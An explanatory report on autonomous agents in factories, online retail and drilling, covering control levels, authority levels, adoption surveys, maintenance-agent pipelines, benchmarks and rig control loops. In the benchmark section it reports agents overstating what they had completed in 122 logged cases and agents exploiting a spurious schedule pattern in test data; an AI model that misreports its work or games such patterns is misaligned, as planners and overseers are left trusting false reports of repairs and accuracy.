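# Autonomous agents in manufacturing, e-commerce and energy exploration: deployment, oversight and accountability

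## What these agents are and which equipment they can reach

An autonomous agent is software that takes in data, chooses an action to meet a set goal and starts that action itself. Companies now use agents in physical operations. In a factory, an agent can decide when a machine goes out of service for repair. On a drilling rig, it can set how hard the bit presses on the rock. In an online shop, it can choose which goods customers see first and how many the warehouse reorders. Anyone who deploys an agent, or later has to judge whether someone else deployed it properly, needs to know early on what it can control and who can stop it.

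The most important part of the definition is the last, that the software starts the action itself. A program that predicts a bearing failure and shows the prediction on a screen is not yet an agent. It becomes one when it is connected to a rule that books a repair, even if the model is unchanged. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives a similar definition, in which an AI agent is any software that uses AI to process data, make decisions and initiate actions on its own. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies wrote the document as voluntary guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure.

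### Three kinds of agent under one name

The simplest kind of agent combines a learned predictor with a fixed rule. For example, engineers can train a model on past vibration readings from factory cooling-water pumps, some of which later failed. The model uses a pump's latest readings to estimate the probability that it will fail within 30 days. If the estimate is above 60%, a rule that an engineer wrote in advance opens a repair job. Only the estimate is learned, and opening a repair job is the only action the agent can take, so an engineer can list beforehand everything it might do. A recommender, the system that ranks products for each shopper, can work the same way on a larger scale. A model predicts the chance that the shopper will buy each item, and a rule puts the item with the highest chance at the top of the page.

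An optimiser in closed loop changes equipment directly and uses the result as its next input. It searches for the set-points (the target values a controller holds, such as a pressure or a speed) that score best against an objective, writes them to the controller, reads how the equipment responded and searches again. For the pump, the task might be to choose the speed *u* that minimises electricity use *E(u)* while keeping the pressure at the furthest machine, *p(u)*, at or above 4 bar. The optimiser may make a stream of small adjustments, with no single event for a person to approve, and a faulty pressure reading directly affects the next adjustment.

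In an LLM agent, a large language model does the planning and calls other software as tools. If told to keep the cooling pumps available through August, it may query the maintenance records, read the manufacturer's manual, check whether the storeroom holds a spare seal and open a repair job, in an order that nobody fixed beforehand. It can do whatever its tools and passwords allow. Even after a successful trial, it may take different steps next time because, as CISA and its partners note, developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output. In factories, agents often have less freedom than this. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, an overview of such systems, judge that industrial applications "remain at an early stage and often rely on predefined workflows".

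One kind of agent can also use another as a tool, as when an LLM agent calls the failure predictor. A buyer who hears only the word "agent" cannot tell whether the language model chooses the action or only writes the report.

### From the sensor to head office

Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. OT differs from office computing mainly in that its logic acts directly on the physical world, so a wrong instruction can wreck equipment or endanger life.

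Engineers commonly draw OT and the business systems above it as a ladder with levels 0 to 5, which they call the Purdue model. The cooling-water pump appears on every rung:

- **Level 0, field devices.** The pressure and vibration sensors sit here, along with the drive that turns the pump's motor.
- **Level 1, local control.** A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer, compares the measured pressure with the set-point, say 5 bar, and speeds the motor up or slows it down.
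- **Level 2, supervisory control.** This is the operator's screen for the line or process, with its alarms. Here the operator types 5.5 bar in place of 5.
- **Level 3, plant-wide systems.** A historian, which is a database of time-stamped readings, holds the pump's vibration record, and a manufacturing execution system tracks the production that needs the water.
- **Levels 4 and 5, business systems.** The pump exists here as an asset number, a maintenance budget and a spare seal on order. SANS, a cyber-security training organisation, puts the networks of the local site at level 4 and those of the whole company at level 5.

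Real plants divide less neatly into levels. In a SANS reference drawing, a historian that serves a single process is on the same level as the operator screens, and the line between levels 0 and 1 is optional.

The boundary between levels 3 and 4 matters most for what an agent can reach. Companies used to keep the two sides apart, sometimes with no connection at all. According to SANS, as demand for plant data grew, administrators connected them through firewalls and a buffer network meant to prevent anything from passing directly between them. NIST also advises separate login credentials for each side.

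According to CISA and its partners, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Some newer PLCs run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads. At level 2, models check for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator, and at level 3 they predict maintenance needs from the historian's data. The agencies' table lists LLMs and AI agents only among the business systems.

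That table has no separate row for the closed-loop optimiser, which would usually sit at level 2 or 3 and send set-points down to the PLC. The PLC still runs the fast loop, partly because AI systems may miss the strict deadlines of OT. The agencies present the whole scheme as examples of established and potential uses, so it is a guide to where to look first, not a substitute for tracing the connections of a particular installation. They also note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI and may need an internet connection to work. A model inside a level 1 device can therefore depend on a vendor's computers that appear nowhere in the plant's own hierarchy.

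### Moving machinery through a work order

Suppose an LLM agent at level 4 has no path to the pump's PLC. It reads a weekly summary from the historian and opens a work order to replace the bearing on Tuesday. A planner releases the order and a technician isolates the pump, so the pump stops even though no command has crossed the firewall.

It is easier to miss the opposite case, in which an agent closes a pump's repair job as a duplicate, or moves it to October to save overtime, and the pump runs until its bearing seizes. Ren and colleagues describe maintenance agents connected to maintenance-management and spare-parts systems. They also describe management agents that draw on enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which holds a company's orders, stock and accounts.

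E-commerce agents can also affect physical operations through business systems alone. A purchasing agent, for example, selects and orders goods for a consumer or a company. If it orders 4,000 cases for a shop that needed 400, lorries and forklifts move the surplus. If it orders the wrong seal for a pump, a technician may discover the mistake only after taking the pump apart.

A network diagram shows only part of an agent's reach. The rest depends on which documents the agent can create, change or cancel, and on whether the people who receive them check them before acting on them.

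### How far an agent may go alone

An authority level sets how much an agent may do without a person. The table uses invented examples to show how the four levels differ. Weight on bit is the force that presses the drill bit against the rock.

| Authority level | Factory | Drilling rig | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Reports bearing wear; a planner decides what to do | Displays a suggested weight on bit; the driller sets it | Lists products that are running low; a buyer orders them |
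| Act after approval | Drafts a work order and issues it once a planner agrees | Sends a new set-point once the driller accepts it | Fills in a purchase order and sends it once a buyer signs |
| Act unless vetoed | Books Tuesday's repair unless the planner cancels by Monday noon | Announces a change and applies it after 30 seconds unless the driller refuses | Sends the order at six o'clock unless the buyer stops it |
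| Act without asking | Trims the pump's speed all day within fixed limits | Adjusts weight on bit continuously within fixed limits | Reorders stock within a budget, with nobody reviewing single orders |

Software that only advises is not an agent under the strict definition, because a person starts the action. The table includes it because a change of permission may be enough to move it to the next level, and because some products that vendors market as agents appear only to advise. IIoT World, a trade site, reports that Honeywell has put AI agents into its Experion Cognition platform to detect anomalies, predict alarms and guide operators through their work. By that description, the agents only give advice.

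Approval and veto differ in what happens when the supervisor, the person who watches the agent and can stop or override it, does not respond. If the supervisor is at lunch, an agent that needs approval waits, while one that is only subject to veto goes ahead when the time for objecting runs out. A veto is therefore useful only if the supervisor is paying attention and has enough time to step in.

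An agent's authority is also separate from its ability. Ren and colleagues rank industrial agents on five capability levels, from tool assistance to self-evolution, according to the complexity and autonomy they can handle. A company can restrict a very capable agent to "advise" and still let a simple rule switch off a pump without human approval. The company decides what to permit based on the possible consequences. CISA and its partners urge particular caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

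### How common such deployments are

Official statistics mostly count firms that use AI, a far wider group than those that let an agent act. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of US firms used AI in the survey period that ended on 3 May 2026. In retail, around 14% used it and about 17% expected to within six months. TechInformed, citing a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives just over 21% of all firms for the second quarter. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in any function during the past two weeks, so a shop whose owner drafted product descriptions with a chatbot in that time counts as an AI user.

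Before November 2025, the bureau asked more narrowly about AI "in producing goods or services". Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, compared the two versions and found that manufacturing's AI use rate rose by 159%, or 7.5 percentage points, with the new wording. That implies a rise from about 4.7% to about 12.2%. Some of the increase may be real growth, but the lower figure is closer to measuring the use of agents that run equipment.

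Data by business function show the same pattern. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, drew on answers from about 117,000 businesses. Among those that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing and 41% in IT, while production, distribution and sourcing, where an agent would move machines or goods, were among the functions least likely to use it. The response rate was only around 10%, so these figures could be off if AI users were more or less likely than others to reply.

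Allen cites a much higher figure from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, in which firms that have adopted AI employ 78% of the workforce. Allen attributes the gap mainly to sampling and to what each survey counts, since large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people. That cannot be the whole explanation, because when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census answers by employment, the share rises only from 18% to 32%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the surveys. Allen suggests, among other things, that senior managers may feel pressure to report AI use.

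In the European Union, 19.95% of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8% of enterprises, as The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports. Eurostat counts machines that move by their own decisions separately from machine learning and workflow automation, as the list in Statistics Netherlands' *AI technologies* (2025) shows. In Eurostat's 2023 data, which IEU Monitoring reposted, 0.9% of enterprises used such machines and 2.6% used machine learning. The 0.9% figure is a closer measure of autonomy than the 19.95% for all AI use, but it is old, and its category covers robots, vehicles and drones, so it omits software that changes a set-point or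 issues an order.

Allen's comparison covers five large industries, of which only manufacturing produces goods. Oil and gas extraction is not among them, so none of these percentages applies to drilling.

Vendors publish bolder figures. Augury's *The State of Production Health 2026* reports that the share of manufacturers using AI at more than half their sites rose from 14% to 42% in a year, and declares the pilot phase over. Parsec, another supplier to factories, concludes from a survey with a sample of 400 that most organisations are still at the pilot or departmental stage. Each company can use its finding to sell its products, Augury to readers who fear they are late and Parsec to readers who fear they are stuck. Vendors also choose whom to survey and what counts as AI. Without a published sampling method, these figures are weak evidence about manufacturers in general, and the two conclusions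 are hard to reconcile.

Such surveys often don't distinguish trials from daily use. Analytics Insight's *AI Adoption in Manufacturing Reaches an Inflection Point in 2026* (2026) reports that 62% of 500 manufacturing professionals were "testing or planning to deploy" agents capable of autonomous decisions. That figure combines trials with plans, so it doesn't show how many use agents routinely. CISA and its partners use an even looser term, "AI-enabled", for any OT system or network with at least one AI component, so a plant with one vibration model on one pump qualifies even if people make every decision. Vendors also use the word "agent" loosely. According to IIoT World, the research firm Gartner considers only about 130 of the thousands of vendors that claim agentic AI to be genuine, and calls this mislabelling "agent washing".

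A pilot may also remain a pilot for economic reasons. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that factories which adopted industrial AI lost productivity and profitability before any longer-term gains. They worked with the Census Bureau on data for 2017 and 2021, before the current language models. A plant manager who judges a trial after a few months may be judging it on these early losses.

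## How a maintenance agent gets from a sensor reading to a work order

A maintenance agent uses readings from a machine to decide whether and when people should work on it. It calculates an anomaly score from the readings, diagnoses the problem and estimates the machine's remaining life, then chooses an action and creates a work order with parts and a date. Separate programs often handle these steps, so an early mistake can reach the technician as an ordinary-looking job. The example is again the cooling-water pumps from the previous section.

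### From vibration to a named fault

A sensor on the pump's bearing housing records vibration thousands of times a second. Software reduces each recording to a few numbers, such as the overall vibration level and the energy at frequencies where particular faults show up. A pit in a bearing's outer ring, for example, causes a small knock each time a ball rolls over it. If the bearing has *n* balls and the shaft turns *f* times a second, the knocks come at a rate of about (*n*/2) × *f* × (1 − *d*/*D*) a second, where *d* is the diameter of a ball and *D* is the diameter of the circle the balls travel on. With eight balls, 25 turns a second and a ratio *d*/*D* of 0.2, the rate is 80 knocks a second. For a pit in the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus and the rate is 120.

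The anomaly score measures how far a reading is from what is normal for this pump. A common choice is the distance from the average divided by the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread. If the vibration level has averaged 2.0 mm per second with a standard deviation of 0.3, a reading of 3.2 scores 4. The average has to come from times when the pump ran at a similar speed and load, or the extra vibration from running faster or under a heavier load will look like a worn bearing.

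The planner can see from a high score that something has changed, but not what. Traditionally, a classifier trained on examples of known faults picks the most likely one. Some newer designs add a language model, which can combine the classifier's answer with alarms, manuals and technicians' notes before it names the fault. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested whether adding a language model improves the diagnosis. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant, first alone and then with the classifier's answer in the prompt. They were right 64.67% of the time alone and 77.43% with the classifier's answer, while the classifier alone was right 83.33% of the time.

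The combination was less accurate than the classifier alone mostly because the language model rejected correct answers from the classifier. In 295 cases the model's first answer was wrong and the classifier's was right, and the final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. The model gave up a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one in only 15 of 99 cases. The prompts may have widened the gap, because they described the classifier's answer as a prior and not as physical evidence, which could have encouraged the models to discount it. Kim's requirement that the classifier make enough mistakes to study may also have widened it. But the combination still did worse when Kim told the models explicitly to weigh the two sources or used a different classifier. A company that adds a language model to a working diagnostic tool should therefore compare the pair with the tool alone. At least one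 of the two was right in 92.76% of cases, so a disagreement between them is a good reason to send a technician to check.

### How long the machine will last

Engineers train remaining-life models on machines with complete records up to breakdown. Published accuracies often look excellent. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) had an agent rebuild 20 published methods for predicting remaining life and diagnosing faults. The agent then ran them under the conditions a plant would face, mostly on machines not included in the training data.

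In tests on simulated jet engines, researchers commonly cap the remaining life at 125 operating cycles before they compute the error, so an engine with 300 cycles left counts as having 125. With this cap, three of four reimplemented prediction methods erred by 13.7 to 18.7 cycles, close to the published figures. Measured against the true remaining life of the same engines, the four methods erred by 31 to 37 cycles. For engines within 125 cycles of failure, where the cap has no effect and planners most need a good estimate, the errors were still 25 to 34 cycles.

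Results for fault diagnosis were worse. Three methods with published accuracies of 99.7% to 99.9% on a set of bearings reached only 58% to 67% when Chen and colleagues held back one whole bearing of each class for testing. All three misclassified the inner-ring damage as outer-ring damage. The original data splits were not available, so the comparison may not be exact. Splitting a single recording between the training and test sets also inflates accuracy, because the model is then tested on a bearing it was trained on. Before relying on a vendor's figure, a buyer should ask whether any training data came from the test machines and whether the remaining life was capped.

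A single estimate of the days until failure is not enough for a decision, because the risk also depends on how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the model predicts that the pump will fail in 45 days, with normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation is 5 days, the chance of a failure within the next 30 days is about 0.1%. If it is 20 days, the chance is 23%.

### When an alarm justifies an action

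If a company has 1,000 pumps and 20 will fail this month, a detector that catches 90% of the failing pumps and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Only 27% of the 67 alarms are correct, and the detector misses two failing pumps.

In general, if *b* is the share of machines about to fail, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *w* the share of healthy machines that it wrongly flags, the probability that an alarm is right is

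*p* = *sb* / (*sb* + *w*(1 − *b*)).

The result depends heavily on *b*. If half the machines in a test set were faulty, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If the pumps were better and only five failed in a month, about 8% would be correct.

Whether 27% is good enough depends on what the company does next. Let *L* be the cost of a breakdown and *C* the cost of an action that averts it. Doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average, and acting costs *C* whether or not the alarm was right. Acting is cheaper when *pL* > *C*, that is, when

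*p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose a breakdown costs 50,000, with 8,000 for the repair and 4,200 for each of ten hours of lost production. A 2,000 inspection is worth its cost if the probability of a breakdown is above 4%, while a 20,000 immediate shutdown is worth it only above 40%. The probability after an alarm is 27%, which justifies an inspection but not a shutdown. Over the month, shutting down all 67 pumps would cost 1.34 million and avert breakdowns worth 900,000. Inspecting them would cost 134,000, or 494,000 in total if each of the 18 bad pumps then needed the 20,000 shutdown.

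The rule assumes that the action prevents the failure, but an inspection alone does not. If the inspection has probability *e* of finding a real fault, and the repair then costs *R*, the threshold becomes *C* / (*e* × (*L* − *R*)). With an 80% chance of finding the fault and a 20,000 repair, an inspection is justified when the probability of failure is above 8.3%, and the alarm still meets that threshold.

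A better detector could also justify the shutdown if it cut the false-flag rate from 5% to below about 2.8%. Waiting may be cheaper, since the same repair might cost 5,000 at a planned stop, which would lower the threshold to 10%. The pump would have to last until then, so the planner needs the remaining-life estimate and its spread.

All these thresholds depend on what a breakdown of this pump would cost. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) cites a Siemens estimate that unplanned downtime costs an average large plant in the surveyed sectors $253 million a year, but a plant-wide average can't be used to estimate the cost of one pump's breakdown. If a standby pump is ready to start, a breakdown may cost little more than the repair. If a breakdown could injure someone, the decision should not rest on a comparison of costs.

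### The work order, the parts and the date

In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, IBM researchers Zhou and Patel (2026) describe how an agent can turn warnings into proposed jobs. They worked with data from 11 chillers, machines that cool water for buildings and data centres. The warnings are either alerts, which a monitoring product raises when a reading meets a preset condition, or statistical anomalies in performance indicators.

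The old work orders were hard to analyse because people had written them by hand in free text, full of jargon and sometimes incomplete, with no code for the fault. Without codes, software could not count how often a compressor overhaul followed a certain alert. Zhou and Patel used a language model and an ISO standard to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes in seven categories, then developed a method for labelling the old orders with them.

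A user asks the agent a question in plain language, naming the machine, task and period. The language model writes a short program that calls prepared functions. One function matches alerts to types of failure and ranks them by frequency and severity. Others start from the anomalies, forecast jobs from the maintenance history, or group jobs that fall close together so that one stop can cover several. The agent then recommends a work order and gives reasons, so in the previous section's terms it advises. Its ranking differs from the threshold rule. Unless the severity rating reflects the cost of a breakdown, a cheap fault that triggers an alert every day can rank above a rare, expensive one.

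Scheduling depends on facts that the machine's sensors don't record, such as technicians' shifts, other jobs on the same line and the season. In 2017, preventive work on one of the chillers was spread fairly evenly over the year, while corrective repairs were concentrated in the summer. If that pattern held in other years, a planner would want the preventive work finished by spring.

The delivery time for parts can determine how soon an agent has to act. Suppose the pump's chance of failing reaches the company's threshold in 12 days and the supplier needs nine days to deliver a bearing. The agent then has to order the bearing within three days, even if the repair itself takes an afternoon. If it books the technician before checking the storeroom, the technician may arrive before the bearing does.

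### What companies have reported from real equipment

NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint, a reference design for factory agents, lets the developers of each installation define which decisions an operator must review, so a buyer has to ask for that installation's approval settings. In NVIDIA's own example, a circuit-board line, an optical inspection alert triggers a second inspection, and a robot automatically takes the board away for rework. Another agent then looks for the cause and writes a report with evidence, but it only recommends a correction to the process.

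The plant NVIDIA names is the Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. Agents there run simulations for rush orders, balancing costs, existing orders, supplies and line set-ups, so a planner does not have to query each system by hand. NVIDIA says this could save up to 20% but gives no baseline or period. The figure is for production planning, so it is not evidence about maintenance.

IBM's *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports on 42 questions from a live system, drawn from industrial work orders. A domain expert confirmed that more than 90% of the answers were correct. The same approach completed only 26.7% of 15 tasks about compressor faults on a metro train, which suggests how much good results depend on the equipment and the questions.

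IBM's Condition Insight uses a language model to judge the condition of equipment from maintenance records and operating data. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's classifications agreed with those of a parallel rule-based program at a rate of 0.68 at first and 0.91 after developers constrained the prompts. The model and the rule-based program can both be wrong about a machine in the same way, so their agreement does not establish that a classification is correct.

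Neither IBM figure measures breakdowns avoided or money saved, and all of these results come from the companies that built the systems. A plant manager can conclude from them that an agent can produce sensible recommendations on familiar equipment. To learn whether the agent pays for itself, the manager would need to compare downtime and repair costs for similar machines with and without it, over a period that extends past the early losses McElheran and colleagues found among factories that adopted AI.

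### How LLM agents score on maintenance tasks

Benchmarks measure more reliably, but more narrowly, whether an agent can do the office work of maintenance on tasks with known answers. *AssetOpsBench*, from IBM, began with 141 tasks about four chillers and two air-handling units, backed by 2.3 million sensor readings and some 4,200 work orders. A coordinating agent directs four specialist agents, which fetch sensor data, link faults to sensors, analyse time series and handle work orders. One task is to forecast a chiller's energy use in a given week. The chiller was off for days, so its recorded power was zero, and the correct response is that the data cannot support a forecast.

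Patel and colleagues tested seven models in 2025. The best, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks. When the models had to write a full plan before taking the first step, the best result fell to 46%. Two smaller models did well at fetching data and diagnosing faults, but one completed only 2 of the 36 work-order tasks and the other only 7. A language model did most of the scoring, after the researchers compared it with human experts on 40 tasks.

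An automated review of 881 logs found 160 cases of poor recovery from errors and 122 in which the agent overstated what it had completed. Overstatement is worse in a plant, because a planner who is wrongly told that the repair job is open will stop worrying about the pump. Agents also failed to ask for clarification about 10% of the time. Letting the specialists ask the coordinator questions raised one model's completion rate from 59% to 66%.

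The benchmark has since grown to 467 tasks in six domains, according to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026). Agents fail most often when they must count across documents, combine several sources or work out which equipment is connected. A planner who wants to know which other pumps received seals from a faulty batch needs the agent to do all three.

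A high score may also fail to carry over to new equipment. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, analysed a competition with 149 registered teams, all using the same older model, Llama 3 70B. Among the 13 teams compared on carrying out a plan, scores on the public tasks had a correlation of −0.13 with scores on hidden tasks about unfamiliar equipment. The public leader dropped from 72.73% to 45.45%. Each phase had only 11 tasks, so that is equivalent to a fall from eight to five, and chance could explain much of it. The public ranking was a poor guide to performance on the hidden tasks, but this does not prove that the two kinds of skill are unrelated. The strongest entries gained by cleaning up answers, adding fallbacks and controlling what information the model received, not by using a new agent design.

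*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from a team that includes IBM staff, tests whether agents can use established engineering algorithms as tools. Its 99 tasks cover remaining life, faults, costs and safety for equipment such as bearings, motors, jet engines and batteries, but not pumps. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 64.6%. In most failures, the agent made correct tool calls in the wrong order. Without the specialised tools, Opus 4.6 solved only 25%. Success rates fell by 21.3 percentage points when agents had to find and load the relevant dataset themselves, and from 84.1% on familiar equipment to 42.7% when they had to carry their approach over from bearings to motors.

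Li and colleagues compare these scores with a level of about 85%, which they say industrial studies typically cite as the requirement for unsupervised work. The threshold rule gives reason to doubt any single figure, because an agent that is wrong 15% of the time may be acceptable for ordering inspections but ruinous for ordering shutdowns.

NextUnit-Bench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests the newest models on a harder task. The agent gets labelled data from some machines and two hours to build a working predictor, which then runs on machines or operating conditions absent from that data. The benchmark covers 24 public datasets, from bearings and batteries to oil wells. The score is 100 × (1 − *E*/*B*), with a minimum of zero, where *E* is the predictor's error and *B* is the average error of two simple, untuned models. A score of 50 means that the predictor's error is half of *B*.

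| Agent's model | Score | Runs with no working predictor | Runs worse than the simple models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.0 | 0.0% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.7 | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 36.1 | 0.0% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.8 | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 16.5 | 3.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.6 | 14.3 | 29.3% | 27.6% |

Conventional automatic model-building software scored at most 18.7, so the better agents are an advance. Only 6 of 30 rebuilt versions of published methods beat Astra's design. But Astra produced a predictor worse than the simple models in nearly one run in ten, and two runs of the same agent could differ by more than 30 points on one dataset. A company that lets an agent build its predictor therefore needs to hold back data from some machines and test each predictor on it.

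The last two models in the table are small enough to run on a plant's own hardware, which matters where data is not allowed to leave the site. Most of Qwen3.6's failures were timeouts. Doubling the time limit to four hours cut its failures from 23 to 12 of 58 runs but did not raise its score. All these results depend on labelled examples from other machines of the same kind, which a company with a new type of pump does not have.

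### How the chain fails and how the failures show

A missed fault shows up as a breakdown with no alarm before it, so somebody has to check every breakdown against the alarm log. In the pump example, there should be about two missed faults a month, and a run of five or six would mean that the detector no longer catches 90% of faults.

Some detectors miss faults because they learned a pattern that holds only in their dataset. In one of the datasets in NextUnit-Bench, faults appeared in every air-handling unit on the same schedule, so the time of a reading was enough to predict them. Most of the strongest agents found and used this pattern. Testing on other units could not expose the problem because those units shared the schedule. When Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less. Such a detector would have been close to useless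 in a real building, where faults don't follow a fixed schedule.

False alarms can make staff less likely to check real ones. In the example, technicians find nothing wrong at 49 of 67 pumps. By calculation, the inspections still save more than they cost, but after enough wasted trips staff may start closing alarms without inspecting the pumps. If they skip half the inspections at random, the share of failing pumps they catch drops from 90% to 45%, even though the detector has not changed. The signs are slower responses and closed alarms with no inspection on record.

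Drift often begins with a change that has nothing to do with maintenance. Suppose the plant raises production and runs its pumps faster, so that healthy pumps vibrate more. If the share of healthy pumps that the detector wrongly flags rises from 5% to 15%, it raises 165 alarms that month, of which 11% are correct. When many machines trigger alarms in the same week, the cause is probably a changed process, since bearings rarely wear out together. Drift in the other direction is harder to notice. If the pumps run slower and vibrate less, the vibration from real damage can stay below the old alarm level, and the first sign of drift is a missed fault.

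Needless repairs can create faults, such as a badly fitted seal or a misaligned coupling. If opening a pump causes a breakdown in 2% of cases, opening the 49 healthy pumps adds about one breakdown a month. That risk raises the threshold for acting by 2 percentage points, from 4% to 6% for the inspection. A check that leaves the pump closed avoids most of the risk. The company can test whether repairs are causing breakdowns by comparing breakdowns in the weeks after a repair with those among similar, untouched pumps.

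The last failure occurs when repairs prevent the breakdowns that the agent predicted. Suppose the agent catches 18 failing bearings and technicians replace them all in time. The maintenance record then shows 67 alarms, none followed by a breakdown, and two breakdowns without an alarm. Anyone who scores the detector from that record will conclude that it was wrong every time. Retraining on the record compounds the error, because the pumps with the month's 18 worst bearings are labeled as pumps that did not fail.

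Statisticians can partly account for prevented failures by counting a pump with a replaced bearing as having lasted at least until the replacement. But the usual methods assume that such pumps were no closer to failure than the rest, which is false when the agent picks the ones that look worst. Outside data will rarely help either. Patel and colleagues reviewed 135 public industrial datasets for *AssetOpsBench*, and only one included work orders or other operational context. The best evidence is the old bearing. If the technician cuts it open and enters a code for its condition before closing the job, the record will show signs of the failure that the repair prevented.

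## How a drilling agent gets from a well plan to commands on the rig

A drilling agent starts from a well plan, in which engineers set out the route of the hole, the diameter of each section and the pressures they expect, and turns it into set-points for the rig's machinery. In closed loop, the agent may change the force on the bit every few seconds, in rock that nobody on the rig can see, whereas a maintenance agent's proposal can usually wait a few hours for a planner.

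### What there is to control

On a rotary rig, a bit at the end of a long string of steel pipe shears or crushes the rock. *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026), a study of models that predict drilling vibration, explains that the bit needs both force and rotation. A hoist holds up most of the string's weight, and the rest presses down on the bit. This force is called weight on bit. A motor at the top of the string, the top drive, turns the string, and some wells have a second motor near the bit. The rate of penetration (ROP) is how fast the hole gets deeper.

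Pumps send drilling fluid, which drillers call mud, down the inside of the pipe. It leaves through the bit and returns through the gap between the pipe and the wall of the hole, carrying the rock cuttings with it. The mud also cools the bit, and its pressure keeps gas, oil and water in the rock from entering the well. If the pressure is too low, they flow in, which is called a kick. If it is too high, the rock cracks and mud drains away.

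Many wells also must follow a curve. A rotary steerable system, a tool behind the bit, deflects the bit to one side while the whole drill string turns. With a bent motor, the driller stops turning the string, aims the bend and lets the string slide forward while the motor alone turns the bit.

### The control loop

Sensors on a drilling rig's hoist, top drive and pumps measure load, torque, rotary speed and mud pressure. Others near the bit measure conditions there, but their signals have to travel up through the well. In *Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations*, a study by the research institute SINTEF for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Ottermo, Wille and colleagues (2023) note that pipe with a built-in cable carries far more data but costs much more. Without such pipe, an agent has to infer much of what the bit is doing from surface readings.

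The agent also has to work out what the rig is doing. A sudden loss of weight on bit is normal when the crew lifts the drill string to add a pipe, but not in the middle of drilling. Identifying the rig's activity was one of the obstacles the oilfield service company SLB faced in moving its software from advice to full control, according to the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* article *New Papers Show Automated, Autonomous Drilling Systems Headed in Right Direction*. SLB addressed this by combining data from several sources.

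Next, the agent looks for better set-points. In a simple search, it raises the weight to 32,000 lbf, waits for the readings to settle and keeps the change if the bit drills more efficiently. It sends each new value to the autodriller, the controller that lets out the hoist's cable to hold the set-point.

Fox, in *Deploying cloud-based drilling automation*, describes the checks this step needs. The driller enters limits in the rig's control system, which rejects any set-point beyond them. The agent needs confirmation that the rig received and carried out each command, and the crew needs one indicator showing who has control. If communication fails, control returns to the driller immediately. Fox works for Corva, which sells such a system, so the article describes good practice as a vendor sees it. A buyer still has to test each check on the actual rig.

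According to Fox, Corva's cloud software reacts about as fast as an attentive driller when the round trip takes 5 to 7 seconds. At 15 seconds, it may be too late to help when a pipe joint hangs up. At 30 seconds, it handles thin alternating layers of rock poorly, and at 60 seconds most closed-loop control becomes impractical. The rig's own PLCs react 25 to 30 times a second, which is at least 125 cycles in 5 seconds. Fox therefore recommends leaving the local automation in place and using the cloud software only to supervise it.

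JPT's *Drilling Automation and Innovation* (2026) compares running the software in the cloud, on computers at the rig and in tools down the hole. A cloud system can draw on data from old wells and on remote experts, but it depends on the network. A rig-site computer keeps working when the network fails, but it relies on the hardware and staff at the site. In one downhole design, engineers load the well plan and its limits into the steering tool, which then corrects for disturbances by itself from minute to minute. The tool accepts only a small set of commands from the surface, so a supervisor has few ways to intervene.

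Within the driller's limits, the agent acts without asking for approval. Fox recommends explicit approval for set-points beyond a manufacturer's rating for a bit or motor, so one agent can have two authority levels on the same rig. The driller still sets the limits, watches the well and takes over when something goes wrong. JPT's *SLB Celebrates a 99% Autonomously Drilled Well Section for Equinor* quotes a paper by Kuwait Oil Company and SLB, which says that people there moved from direct control to monitoring the system, validating its decisions and intervening when necessary. The crew also normally decides whether to close the well in an emergency, although some rigs can do this automatically.

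### Scoring one setting against another

To choose between two settings, the agent needs a score. A common one is mechanical specific energy (MSE), the mechanical energy that the rig spends to remove a unit volume of rock. In US field units,

MSE = WOB/*A* + 120π·*N*·*T*/(*A*·ROP),

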